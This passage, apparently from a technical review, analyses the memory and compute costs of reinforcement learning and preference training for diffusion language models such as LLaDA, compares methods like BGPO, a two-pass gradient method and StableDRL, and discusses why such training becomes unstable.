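DPO needs 144 GB for the policy and the reference model. GRPO with a drift penalty and a learned reward needs 160 GB, and PPO, which also trains a value network, needs 288 GB. These figures would be the same for an autoregressive model of the same size.

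An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so trainers divide these items among several chips. Dividing DPO's 144 GB across eight chips takes 18 GB per chip.

### The cost of one masked sample

The software computes a gradient by working backwards through the network, using intermediate values from the forward pass. These values make up the computation graph, which stays in memory until the backward pass has used it.

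LLaDA has 32 layers, represents each token inside the network by 4,096 numbers, and has a vocabulary of 126,464 tokens. For a prompt and response with a combined length of 4,096 tokens, the two main parts of the graph are

output scores: 4,096 tokens × 126,464 scores × 2 bytes ≈ 1.04 GB

layer inputs: 32 layers × 4,096 tokens × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 1.07 GB

The second figure applies only if the trainer stores just the input to each layer and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. This technique, called gradient checkpointing, adds roughly one forward pass. Without it, the trainer would store about 20 times as much per layer, and the 1.07 GB would become roughly 20 GB.

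One masked sample therefore takes about 2.1 GB. An autoregressive model with the same dimensions would also need 2.1 GB for a forward pass, but it needs only one pass per response instead of n. A DPO pair has two responses, so the trainer of a diffusion model has to keep 2n policy graphs:

| Model and number of masked samples | Policy graphs per pair | Memory for the graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 2 | 4.2 GB |
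| Diffusion, n = 1 | 2 | 4.2 GB |
| Diffusion, n = 8 | 16 | 34 GB |
| Diffusion, n = 128 | 256 | 540 GB |

The reference model runs on the same masked samples, but it is not being trained, so the software can discard its intermediate values immediately.

Adding chips reduces the fixed memory each chip holds but not the memory for its graphs, because each chip normally works on its own pair. With eight chips and n = 8, each chip holds 18 GB of fixed memory and 34 GB of graphs. With n = 16, the total would be about 86 GB per chip, too much for an H100.

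These figures are close to a minimum for software that stores the output scores. Many programs convert the scores to 32-bit numbers, which doubles their size, and the backward pass needs additional memory. Memory use falls in proportion to text length, so a masked sample of 512 tokens needs about 0.26 GB by this calculation. Training software can need much more. Lin and colleagues could fit only two to four masked samples per response in ELBO-based reinforcement learning, even with responses of at most 512 tokens.

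### Why the graphs have to stay in memory together

In supervised training, the loss is an average over masked samples, so its gradient is the average of the per-sample gradients. The trainer can therefore process one masked sample at a time, adding its gradient to a running total and discarding the computation graph before starting the next. With this procedure, called gradient accumulation, memory use does not grow with the number of masked samples, n.

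DPO puts the average over masked samples inside a non-linear function, −log σ(ŝ), so the gradient of each sample's contribution is multiplied by σ(−ŝ), which depends on all the samples.

Suppose a trainer uses two masked samples of each response. The first samples give a preference score of 1 and the second give 3, so the average ŝ is 2. The trainer should multiply both gradients by σ(−2) = 0.12. A trainer who finished with the first samples before running the second would instead multiply the first gradient by σ(−1) = 0.27 and the second by σ(−3) = 0.05. That would minimise the average of two separate losses, which is the upper bound that Borso and colleagues chose so that they could train on one masking at a time.

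Standard training software gets the correct gradient by running all the forward passes, computing the loss, and then making a single backward pass through all of them. It therefore holds all 2n computation graphs in memory until the last forward pass is finished.

PPO and GRPO have the same difficulty when they use ELBOs. Their probability ratio is

ρ = exp( B̂(y) − B̂_old(y) )

where B̂ and B̂_old are the ELBO estimates under the current and old policies. The exponential is non-linear, so all n graphs for a response have to stay in memory. Different responses contribute separate terms to a sum, however, so the trainer can process them one at a time.

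The losses in wd1 and the basic form of DMPO avoid the problem because each is a fixed weight times the estimated log-probability, so gradient accumulation works. Diffu-GRPO also avoids it because it makes only one pass and so needs only one policy graph per response.

### Backpropagating through every denoising step

All the reinforcement learning methods described so far use the reward only as a number in the update. They don't differentiate the reward with respect to the response, so the policy can generate rollouts without storing computation graphs.

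If a neural network produces the reward, the trainer could instead differentiate the reward directly. The gradient would run from the score back through the response and every denoising step to the policy's parameters. DRAKES, a method for DNA and protein models, works this way. The trainer has to replace discrete token choices with a smooth approximation, because a choice between "table" and "counter" has no gradient.

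This approach needs a graph for every step. A 4,096-token text generated in 256 steps would need 256 × 2.1 GB, or about 540 GB, and even a 512-token text would need about 68 GB. The reward model's graph would add to this.

Image models have the same problem. In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) considered applying DPO to a whole denoising path, which usually has 20 to 50 steps. They report that this takes about 6 GB of memory per step and more than 100 GB in total, even with LoRA, a memory-saving technique. They instead applied the preference loss to each step separately.

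### What LoRA saves

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W + BA

where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain only 131,072. Adding such adapters to every weight matrix in LLaDA's layers gives about 42 million trainable parameters, or 0.5 per cent of the model.

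Only the adapters need gradients, master copies and Adam's averages. The adapters and this training state take about 0.7 GB, and the frozen weights take 16 GB, so the policy needs about 17 GB instead of 128 GB.

LoRA also makes a separate reference model unnecessary. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model and differs from it only through the adapters, so the trainer can switch the adapters off to get the reference model's predictions. With LoRA, DPO's fixed memory use falls from 144 GB to 17 GB.

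*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested LoRA with PPO on the autoregressive model Llama 7B. Training took 68 GB of memory with LoRA and an estimated 220 GB without it. Switching off adapters to recover the frozen models saved about another 20 per cent. Using one base model for all four roles (policy, reference, reward and value) left room to process four responses at a time instead of one, and the time per response fell from 18.8 to 6.5 seconds.

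LoRA does little to shrink the computation graphs. The gradient for an adapter in the first layer still has to pass back through all the later layers, and each adapter also needs the input of the matrix it modifies. At 4,096 tokens, DPO with LoRA and n = 8 needs about 17 GB of fixed memory and 34 GB for graphs, which fits on a single H100. Increasing n to 16 takes slightly more memory than one chip has. Full fine-tuning with n = 8 would need at least four chips.

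The figures from Santacroce and colleagues seem to contradict this. They list 12.5 GB of activations (the intermediate values) with LoRA and 101.3 GB without it. The 101.3 GB figure is an estimate scaled up from other measurements. Activations alone can't easily explain it when the model and batch size are the same, and it may include gradients or other training data.

Training only adapters does not necessarily make the results worse. According to the review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), RLHF with LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B, and other reinforcement learning experiments found comparable results even at very low ranks. That evidence comes from autoregressive models, but LoRA is also common in work on diffusion language models. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (2026)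 describes it as part of the standard set-up shared by *d1*, *d2*, wd1 and *SPG*.

### Why rollouts are expensive

Online reinforcement learning also has to generate its training data. A Transformer computes a key and a value for each position. The key helps determine how much weight other positions give it, and the value carries the information they receive from it. In an autoregressive model, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the tokens to its left, so they never change and the model can store them in a key-value cache. Each new token then requires computation at only one position, so generating 512 tokens takes about 512 single-position computations.

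*NPU Design for Diffusion Language Model Inference* (2026) explains that LLaDA's original procedure recomputes all keys and values at every step because its positions attend in both directions. Without counting the prompt, generating 512 tokens in 256 steps requires 256 × 512 = 131,072 per-token computations of keys and values, 256 times as many as in the autoregressive case.

The difference in time is much smaller. When an autoregressive model generates a single response, it spends most of its time loading weights from memory. Once the weights are loaded, a chip can process hundreds of positions almost as quickly as one, so diffusion models can be faster for a single user. In reinforcement learning, however, the trainer generates many responses at once, and an autoregressive model can use each load of weights for all of them. Diffusion models therefore lose some of their speed advantage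 during rollouts.

Counting passes gives a rough idea of how the work divides. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training on one masked sample costs about three forward passes. Take a response of 256 tokens, generated two tokens at a time, and an ELBO with n = 8:

| Work per response | Forward-pass equivalents |
|---|---|
| Generating the response | 128 |
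| Old policy's ELBO | 8 |
| Reference model's ELBO | 8 |
| One update of the current policy | 24 |

Generation accounts for 76 per cent of this total. If the trainer makes four updates on the same response, the share falls to 53 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* makes a similar count for ESPO, the method from *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*. In that count, generation takes 256 of 352 forward-pass equivalents, or 73 per cent.

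### Measured shares of training time

For autoregressive models, rollouts also take a large share of the training time. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour (2026) timed 60 steps of GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter model. Rollouts took 49 per cent of the time with ordinary response lengths and 58 per cent with longer reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) says rollouts can take 70 per cent of the compute when responses run to 16,000 tokens.

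The evidence for diffusion models is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Lin and colleagues report that rollouts take up most of the time in each training step. Their method used 16 masked samples and the method they compared it with used four, but its average training step took only slightly longer. He and colleagues trained on 16 denoising steps per response and found that this required about as much computation as the rollout, so the rollout accounted for roughly half the total. That share would probably have been higher without the cache they used for rollouts.

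A third estimate comes from an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* that ran each setting for 48 hours on eight H200 chips. The run that trained on 4 denoising steps per response completed about 4,400 updates, compared with 3,600 for 8 steps and 2,400 for 16. An update therefore took about 39, 48 and 72 seconds respectively. Extrapolating to zero steps suggests that, with 8 steps, between half and two-thirds of the time went on work that did not depend on how many steps were used for training. Most of that work was probably generation.

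The middle setting also gave the best accuracy on GSM8K, 86.1 per cent compared with 83.6 for each of the others. With 4 steps, each update used too little of the denoising path. With 16, each update was more accurate, but the trainer completed too few of them with limited compute.

### Approximate caching

Most keys and values in a full-attention model change very little at each step, although all of them can change. *Attention Is All You Need for KV Cache in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) found that the changes grow with layer depth. A sampler can therefore reuse old keys and values for a while without changing the output much.

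Fast-dLLM, a widely used method, generates text in blocks. At the start of each block, it runs the network on the whole text and caches the keys and values. Its simpler version then reuses the cached keys and values for everything before the block and recomputes the rest. The faster version also reuses those for the masked positions after the block, so with 32-token blocks in a 512-token response, most steps process only 32 positions instead of 512.

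*DARE* (2026), a software framework for training diffusion language models, combines Fast-dLLM with faster attention code, which cut rollout time from 161.6 to about 73.4 seconds. Yang, Jiang and colleagues report that adding faster code for the training passes made reinforcement learning about four times faster overall.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models* that full-attention models perform worse with a cache. In reinforcement learning, the cache's approximation also creates a training-inference mismatch, because the cached model that generates the responses differs slightly from the model that the trainer updates.

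### How block-wise models reduce the cost

Block-wise models avoid this approximation for finished blocks. No block attends to later ones, so a finished block's keys and values never change and the model can store them exactly.

Block-wise models also take less compute to train. Suppose a model generates 512 tokens in blocks of four, revealing one token per step, and training requires the probability of the whole denoising path. A full-attention model needs 512 forward passes, one for each state on the path. A block-wise model can process the finished response together with a partly masked copy, with each masked block attending only to itself and the finished blocks before it. One pass then covers the first step of all 128 blocks, and four passes cover the whole path. Each input is about twice as long because it contains the text twice, but the total compute is still far lower.

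Wang and colleagues use this in their reinforcement learning method, TraceRL. For full-attention models, TraceRL instead merges neighbouring denoising steps, which reduces the number of passes but makes the path less exact. In their supervised experiments, training on about 0.6 million tokens in block order required Dream, a full-attention model, to process 39.2 million tokens, and SDAR, a block-wise model, to process only 2.2 million. The two models used different block sizes (16 and 4), so the comparison is not exact.

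Block-wise models can also use fast generation software built for autoregressive models. Yang and colleagues' *DARE* reports that this software and faster training code together made reinforcement learning more than 14 times faster for block-wise models. However, small blocks limit how many tokens the model can reveal at once, which limits generation speed.

*DiRL* (Zhu, Wan et al., 2025) improved on TraceRL's software for SDAR. Faster attention code made training passes nearly six times faster. *DiRL* also kept the model loaded in the generation software and updated its weights there, instead of saving and reloading the model at every step as TraceRL did. Together, these changes increased throughput by a factor of 2.5 for responses of 8,192 tokens.

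Generation became only modestly faster, since TraceRL already used an efficient system for it. If its speed had not changed, these figures would imply that rollouts took between 28 and 40 per cent of the original step and at least 70 per cent of the faster one. Eliminating the training passes from the faster step would then save less than a third of its time.

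## Ways to reduce the memory cost

In online reinforcement learning, computation graphs take up most of the memory that grows with the number of masked samples. Trainers normally keep every graph until they have computed the loss, because the loss is a non-linear function of an average over the samples. Lin and colleagues' boundary-guided policy optimisation (BGPO) uses a different loss that the trainer can process one masked sample at a time. A trainer can also keep the original loss and save as much memory by running the policy one extra time on each masked sample.

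### How BGPO works

Without clipping, the objective for one response is its advantage A times its probability ratio. With n masked samples, the estimate is

A · exp( (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n )

where dⱼ is the contribution of masked sample j to the ELBO under the current policy, minus its contribution under the old policy. BGPO moves the average outside the exponential, using a different inequality for good and bad responses.

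For a positive advantage, it uses the fact that the curve eᵘ never falls below its tangent at zero, the line 1 + u. Therefore

A · exp( average of dⱼ ) ≥ (1/n) · Σⱼ A · (1 + dⱼ)

For a negative advantage, it uses Jensen's inequality. The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the direction:

A · exp( average of dⱼ ) ≥ (1/n) · Σⱼ A · exp(dⱼ)

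Both right-hand sides are sums with one term per masked sample, so the trainer can accumulate gradients term by term and keep only one computation graph in memory at a time.

Both are also lower bounds on the original objective and equal it at the start, when every dⱼ is zero. If training raises either bound above its starting value, the original objective must have risen by at least as much.

Suppose two masked samples have d₁ = 0.4 and d₂ = −0.2. Their average is 0.1, so the probability ratio is 1.105. For a good response (A = +1), the objective is 1.105 and the bound is 1.10. For a bad response (A = −1), the objective is −1.105 and the bound is −1.155. If the values were 2.1 and −1.9 instead, the average would still be 0.1 and the objective for the bad response would still be −1.105, but its bound would fall to −4.16. The bound for bad responses is loose when the masked samples disagree.

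If the trainer makes only one update per batch of rollouts, training is strictly on-policy and every dⱼ is zero at the time of the update. Lin and colleagues prove that BGPO's objective and the original then have the same gradient, which is

A · gradient of the ELBO estimate

This is the ordinary policy gradient with the ELBO in place of the log-probability. The much simpler objective A · B̂(y), where B̂(y) is the ELBO estimate, has the same gradient. It is already a sum over masked samples, so BGPO's bounds aren't needed to save memory in this case.

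The bounds matter only when the trainer makes further updates on the same rollouts. Even then, the gradient for good responses is A times the gradient of the ELBO estimate, because the old policy's contribution is a constant. The weights change only for bad responses, where each masked sample's gradient is multiplied by exp(dⱼ).

### What the extra samples add

Lin and colleagues tested BGPO on the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA with eight H800 chips and responses of up to 512 tokens. They compared it with diffu-GRPO, which makes one pass, and with an online version of VRPO, which uses the original exponential objective. BGPO's memory use did not change with n, but online VRPO ran out of memory at n = 8. They therefore trained online VRPO with four masked samples, or two for programming, and BGPO with 16, or 32 for Sudoku.

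| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | Sudoku | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 39.6 | 79.3 | 45.1 | 39.1 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| Diffu-GRPO | 43.1 | 82.1 | 47.0 | 40.3 | 26.7 | 53.1 |
| Online VRPO | 44.1 | 83.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 84.8 |
| BGPO | 45.7 | 84.3 | 47.6 | 41.7 | 26.9 | 87.5 |

BGPO scored highest on all six tasks, and its Countdown score is the highest that Ma and colleagues list for any diffusion model. But most of the improvement on Countdown came from replacing the one-pass estimate with an ELBO estimate that needed only four masked samples. On Sudoku, BGPO with 32 samples did no better than diffu-GRPO with a single pass.

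A second experiment changed only the number of masked samples:

| n | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaDA | 39.6 | 79.3 |
| 1 | 43.5 | 83.5 |
| 2 | 44.1 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 44.1 | 83.0 |
| 8 | 45.3 | 83.9 |
| 16 | 45.7 | 84.3 |

With a single masked sample (n = 1), BGPO achieved 3.9 of the 6.1 points gained on MATH500 and 4.2 of the 5.0 points gained on GSM8K, so most of the gain did not depend on saving memory. The GSM8K score fell by a point between n = 1 and n = 2, although Lin and colleagues describe the improvement with n as consistent. On MATH500, the difference between n = 1 and n = 16 is 11 problems out of 500, and they report no repeated runs. More samples probably help somewhat, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

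The small benefit makes sense because, in strictly on-policy training, the ELBO estimate is not inside a non-linear function, so its noise does not bias the update. Each update also averages over many responses, which reduces the noise from masking even when n = 1.

An on-policy gradient is an unbiased estimate of the ELBO's gradient for any n. Lin and colleagues report that the gradient's bias falls as n grows, but they computed the gradient for the same batch only eight times and compared it with one from 256 masked samples. The bias they measured is presumably noise that remained after averaging the eight gradients.

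In the table, BGPO with n = 4 scored 44.1 and 83.0, almost the same as online VRPO with n = 4, which scored 44.1 and 83.3. This fits the theory if both were trained on-policy, since their gradients would then be identical.

To test the two inequalities, Lin and colleagues made two updates per batch of rollouts. BGPO, which combines the inequalities, scored 44.9 on MATH500, compared with 42.1 when the tangent was used for all responses and 43.1 when Jensen's inequality was. In theory the combination should be better, because each inequality gives an upper bound when the advantage has the wrong sign. But all three versions have the same gradient in the first update, so a difference of 2 or 3 points is surprisingly large and may be partly chance.

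Yang and colleagues later reran several methods on LLaDA with the same settings in their framework, DARE. They used 16 masked samples for the methods that need an ELBO estimate. Coupled-GRPO instead uses two complementary masked samples.

| Method | Masked samples | GSM8K | MATH | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | – | 76.5 | 34.6 | 16.8 | 26.2 |
| Diffu-GRPO | 1 | 83.7 | 40.6 | 10.7 | 31.8 |
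| Coupled-GRPO | 2 | 85.3 | 41.0 | 77.9 | 21.3 |
| SPG | 16 | 83.5 | 40.6 | 10.1 | 27.9 |
| BGPO | 16 | 82.3 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 42.6 |

Yang and colleagues found that BGPO's gains in mathematics were close to those Lin and colleagues found, but its Countdown score was 10.0 instead of 87.5. They report that Countdown training became unstable with BGPO, diffu-GRPO and SPG. Lin and colleagues evaluated checkpoints every 20 steps and reported the best one, which would hide a late collapse, so the two results may be less contradictory than they look.

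Coupled-GRPO beat BGPO on three of the four tasks with an eighth as many masked samples. The methods differ in other ways, but the comparison gives little reason to think that online reinforcement learning is limited mainly by too few masked samples.

### Keeping the original loss

Computing the gradient of the exponential doesn't inherently require keeping all n graphs in memory, although Lin and colleagues write that it does, and Zhu and colleagues say the same of VRPO in *DiRL*. The requirement holds when the software makes a single backward pass through the whole loss.

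Suppose the loss is f(s), where s is a sum of contributions sⱼ from the masked samples. By the chain rule,

gradient of f(s) = f′(s) · Σⱼ gradient of sⱼ

The factor f′(s) depends on all the samples, but it is only a number, and computing it takes the values of the contributions and not their graphs. The trainer can therefore work in two passes:

1. Run the policy on every masked sample without storing graphs, add up the contributions and compute f′(s).
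2. Run the policy on the same masked samples again, one at a time. For each one, store the graph, compute the gradient, multiply it by f′(s), add it to the total and discard the graph.

The policy must not change between the passes, and both passes must use the same masks. If the network uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of it during training, both passes must also switch off the same parts. The gradient is then the same as the standard method's, apart from rounding.

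In the DPO example from the previous section, the first pass would compute the correct factor, σ(−2) = 0.12, and the second pass would multiply both samples' gradients by it.

The extra cost follows from counting passes. For one DPO pair with n = 8, the trainer evaluates 16 masked samples under each model. If a forward pass costs one unit and a backward pass two, the work is:

| Work per pair | Standard | Two passes |
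|---|---|---|
| Reference model, forward | 16 | 16 |
| Policy, forward without graphs | – | 16 |
| Policy, forward with graphs | 16 | 16 |
| Policy, backward | 32 | 32 |
| **Total** | **64** | **80** |
| Policy graphs in memory at once | 16 | 1 |

The two-pass method takes 25 per cent more computation but reduces the memory needed for the graphs of a 4,096-token prompt and response from 34 GB to about 2.1 GB. The memory figures assume gradient checkpointing, which adds about 16 units to both columns of the table and so lowers the extra computation to 20 per cent. If the trainer has computed the reference model's ELBOs in advance, the totals in the table become 48 and 64, so the two-pass method takes a third more computation.

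Memory would no longer limit the number of masked samples. With n = 128, the graphs would still need only 2.1 GB instead of 540 GB, but the computation would be 16 times that for n = 8. With LoRA, which reduces the fixed memory to about 17 GB, preference training on LLaDA would need roughly 19 GB in total. A trainer with memory to spare could process a few masked samples at a time to make better use of the chip.

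The method also works for PPO and GRPO, including their clipping, which BGPO leaves out. The factor for each response is its advantage times its probability ratio, or zero if clipping has removed the response from the update. When the factor is zero because of clipping, the trainer can skip the second pass. The first update on a batch needs no extra pass, because the ratio is known to be 1. For the 256-token response in the previous section, where generation and one update take 168 forward-pass equivalents, each later update would need 8 more.

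Some losses have more than one non-linear term. *ESPO*, the method from *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, divides the difference between the current and old ELBOs by the response's length before taking the exponential. Without the division, a difference of 0.02 per token would give a 512-token response a ratio of about 28,000. ESPO also penalises drift with half the squared difference between the policy's and the reference model's ELBOs. BGPO's inequalities do not cover this squared term. With two passes, the trainer only has to add the derivatives of both terms to get a single factor for each response.

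The two-pass method lets a larger n fit in memory. It computes the same gradient as before, so it doesn't reduce noise or bias at a given n. A larger n probably helps DPO more than on-policy reinforcement learning, because noise in the preference score biases DPO's updates.

### A precedent in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent related texts by similar vectors, has used the same idea since 2021. The loss for each text compares it with every other text in the batch, so ordinary gradient accumulation computes the wrong gradient. *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this with gradient caching. The method computes all the vectors without storing graphs, calculates how the loss depends on each vector, and then runs the network again on small parts of the batch.

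Gao and colleagues tested gradient caching on a system that retrieves passages to answer questions. The original version needed eight GPUs and found an answer among its top 20 passages for 78.4 per cent of questions. With caching, they trained it on a single consumer graphics card and reached 79.3 per cent, a difference they attributed to chance. Ordinary accumulation over small batches reached 77.2 per cent. Caching took about 20 per cent more time than accumulation, close to the estimate for DPO above.

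Gradient caching is still used for larger networks. *AFMRL* (2026), for example, uses it to train a multimodal language model on shopping data. It should be simpler for a diffusion language model, because the trainer stores only one number per DPO pair instead of a vector for every text. But Lin and colleagues did not include it in their memory comparison, and the figures given here for diffusion models are calculated, not measured.

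### One pass for many blocks

LLaDA2.1's developers instead reduced the number of passes with ELBO-based block-level policy optimisation (EBPO), a method designed for block-wise models. If the trainer evaluated each block separately, a 4,096-token response in blocks of 32 would need 128 passes for every masking rate.

Bie and colleagues instead use the combined pass described in the previous section, in which attention rules let the model process a masked and a complete copy of the response together. Each pass gives predictions for all blocks at one masking rate. The trainer repeats this for several masking rates, adds up the weighted results and uses the total in PPO's clipped probability ratio.

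The saving grows with the length of the response. In the example, 128 separate passes would process about 264,000 tokens, because each pass would have to include all the earlier blocks. The combined pass processes 8,192, about 32 times fewer. For a response eight times as long, the saving would be about 256-fold. Bie and colleagues' claim that the method is faster by orders of magnitude is therefore plausible, although they give no timings.

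However, the comparison is with a slow way to train block-wise models. A full-attention model such as the original LLaDA already evaluates a whole masked response in one pass, with an input half as long.

With LLaDA's layer sizes and gradient checkpointing, the graph for EBPO's combined pass would take about 3.2 GB. That is much less than the roughly 70 GB needed to keep the graphs of 128 separate passes, but more than the 2.1 GB a full-attention model would need. EBPO's ratio is also non-linear, so standard software would have to keep one graph for every masking rate. The two-pass method would remove that requirement too.

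Under the attention rules, the model uses only about a quarter of the possible links between positions in the two copies. *Block Diffusion* (2025), which Bie and colleagues cite for the technique, skips the unused regions of the calculation with FlexAttention, a tool for writing fast attention code. This made a forward pass about 15 per cent faster.

### Training frameworks

DARE and *DiRL* speed up training mainly through better software. He and colleagues' framework, Drift, instead trains on only some of the denoising steps. The table compares them with EBPO:

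| System | Memory | Time | Scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBPO (LLaDA2.1) | No measurements | One pass covers all blocks | 16 and 100 billion parameters |
| DARE | No measurements | About 4 times faster for masked models, over 14 times for block-wise ones | Reinforcement learning at 7 and 8 billion parameters |
| *DiRL* | No measurements | 2.5 times the throughput of TraceRL | 8 billion parameters, 128 H200 chips |
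| Drift | One graph at a time | Trains on 16 of about 256 steps | 7 and 8 billion parameters, short texts |

Some of DARE's features should save memory, though Yang and colleagues present them mainly as time savers. For the block-wise model SDAR, the framework computes the loss without storing the output scores for the whole vocabulary. Those scores make up about half of the 2.1 GB graph calculated for LLaDA. DARE can also divide a long text among several chips, so that each holds only part of the graph. Its reinforcement learning experiments leave out the drift penalty by default, so they need no reference model.

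DARE also skips the padding that makes texts in a batch equally long, which cut the time for one step of supervised training from 22.1 to 10.8 seconds.

Zhu and colleagues tested *DiRL* on much longer responses than most other work used. They first fine-tuned SDAR on worked solutions from a stronger model, then ran 40 steps of reinforcement learning with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens. The resulting model scored 85.1 on MATH500 and averaged 54.0 across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with an average of 46.5 for the model trained with TraceRL. These scores do not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the supervised fine-tuning.

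*DiRL* duplicates both the prompt and the response in each training pass, whereas TraceRL duplicates only the response. For a 1,024-token prompt and an 8,192-token response, duplicating the prompt makes the input about 6 per cent longer. It also makes the attention pattern more regular, which helps FlexAttention skip unneeded parts of the computation. Code like FlexAttention usually avoids storing a full table of attention scores, which at this length would take over 0.6 GB per attention head in each layer. *DiRL* may therefore save a good deal of memory, but Zhu and colleagues measured only time.

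Drift (He et al.) is the closest to BGPO in how it saves memory. It defines the loss as a sum over denoising steps and applies any clipping within each step, so the trainer can accumulate gradients one step at a time without an inequality or a second pass. It samples 16 steps at random, favouring those in which the model was less certain of the tokens it revealed.

At each chosen step, the policy learns from every hidden token it gives a probability of at least 0.2, not just the ones the sampler revealed next. Each pass then uses about 13 per cent of the response's tokens instead of 2 per cent. With 256-token responses, MATH500 accuracy rose from 36.4 to 43.8 for LLaDA and from 38.0 to 48.6 for Dream. Pruning can also save time during rollouts, as in *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

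Drift processes one graph at a time, but He et al. still report frequent out-of-memory errors during both rollouts and training. They had to limit training texts to 320 tokens for LLaDA and 256 for Dream. A single graph should be small at these lengths, so the errors probably had more to do with the rollouts or the fixed memory needed for the model and optimiser.

New methods for language models in general are reducing this fixed memory use. *LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compresses the gradients into much smaller matrices and uses these to update the model. This cut average memory use in reinforcement learning by up to 45.7 per cent without reducing performance. It also made it possible to train a 27-billion-parameter model for more than 1,100 steps on eight GPUs, where the standard Adam optimiser ran out of memory. A trainer could in principle combine LoGRA, which reduces the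 memory for gradients and the optimiser, with processing one masked sample at a time, which reduces the memory for computation graphs.

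## Why training becomes unstable

Unstable training can be hard to spot because the reward may climb for hundreds of steps before it suddenly falls and stays low, a failure researchers call reward collapse. Instability affects quite different methods. When Yang and colleagues reran BGPO, diffu-GRPO and SPG on Countdown, training became unstable with all three.

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why reinforcement learning becomes unstable in diffusion language models: noise in the probability ratio, a mismatch between generation and training, concentration on a few denoising paths, and variance from how the model generates responses. Several of these can affect the same run, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

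### Noise in the probability ratio

PPO and GRPO multiply a response's advantage by its probability ratio, which for a diffusion model is usually the exponential of a difference between two ELBO estimates. The exponential enlarges positive errors more than negative ones. Suppose the true ratio is 1 and the estimated log-ratio has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the estimated ratios are then below 1, but the average of all the ratios is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, and about one in twenty is above 5. With a standard deviation of 2, the average is 7.4.

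Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, trace reward collapse to such extreme ratios. They report that the estimated ratio for a single rollout can reach about 100,000. GRPO leaves some of these values unclipped because its objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms.

With ε = 0.2 and an estimated ratio of 50, a good response with A = +1 contributes only 1.2, but a bad response with A = −1 contributes −50. This asymmetry is useful for an autoregressive model, where a ratio of 50 means that the policy has made a bad response 50 times as probable and should correct the mistake quickly. For a diffusion model, the ratio of 50 may come entirely from masking noise, and the trainer then makes a huge, unwarranted update.

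Zhong and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which an extreme ratio causes a gradient spike, the spike moves the policy far from the one that generated the responses, and the larger distance makes the next ratios even noisier. The last step is plausible, because shared masks cancel most of the noise only while the two models respond to masks in similar ways.

They also prove, under several conditions, that after one bad response causes a spike, a lower bound on the probability of another spike cannot fall. But the proof covers only repeated updates on a single batch of rollouts. When the trainer generates new rollouts, the current policy becomes the old one and the distance between them returns to zero. Their explanation of a collapse that builds up over hundreds of steps therefore depends on the experiments.

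Their remedy, StableDRL, updates the policy in the direction

Σ cⱼAⱼgⱼ / Σ cⱼ, with cⱼ = clip(ρⱼ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)

where gⱼ is the gradient of the estimated log-probability of response j and the sums run over the group. The clipping now applies whatever the sign of the advantage. Dividing by the sum of the clipped ratios, instead of the number of responses, turns the update into a weighted average, so it can't grow when many ratios in a group happen to be high together. Zhong and colleagues use ε = 5, which caps every ratio at 6. The lower limit of −4 has no effect, since ratios are always positive.

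Suppose a group has one correct response (advantage +0.75) and three wrong ones (−0.25 each). All the true ratios are 1, but noise raises the estimate for one wrong response to 50. Under GRPO, the correct response gets a weight of 0.75/4 = 0.19 and the noisy one gets −12.5/4 = −3.1, so the noise dominates the update. StableDRL clips the noisy ratio to 6 and divides by the sum of the ratios, 9, which gives weights of 0.08 and −0.17. The noisy response still has too much weight, but it can no longer ruin the policy in one step.

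The experiments updated all of LLaDA's parameters instead of using LoRA. GRPO's reward collapsed after about 300 steps, while StableDRL remained stable for over 1,000. Zhong and colleagues also ran a stress test on GSM8K, pairing easily predicted masked samples with difficult ones to make the ratios explode. They left the data and rewards unchanged. ESPO, which normally collapsed late in training, collapsed immediately in this test, whereas StableDRL lost only a little reward. StableDRL itself collapsed when they removed either the clipping or the normalisation, or raised ε to 100.

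This is good evidence that extreme ratios can destroy a run, but weaker evidence that they cause most collapses. ESPO divides the log-ratio by response length before taking the exponential, so a ratio of 100,000 would require the two ELBOs to differ by about 11.5 per token, which masking noise alone could hardly produce. The formula in Zhong and colleagues' explanation omits this division. They also found that the reward collapsed with a plain policy gradient, where the ratio is fixed at 1. SPG, which also uses no ratio, degraded with and without the artificial noise, which they attribute to reusing rollouts without correcting for their age.

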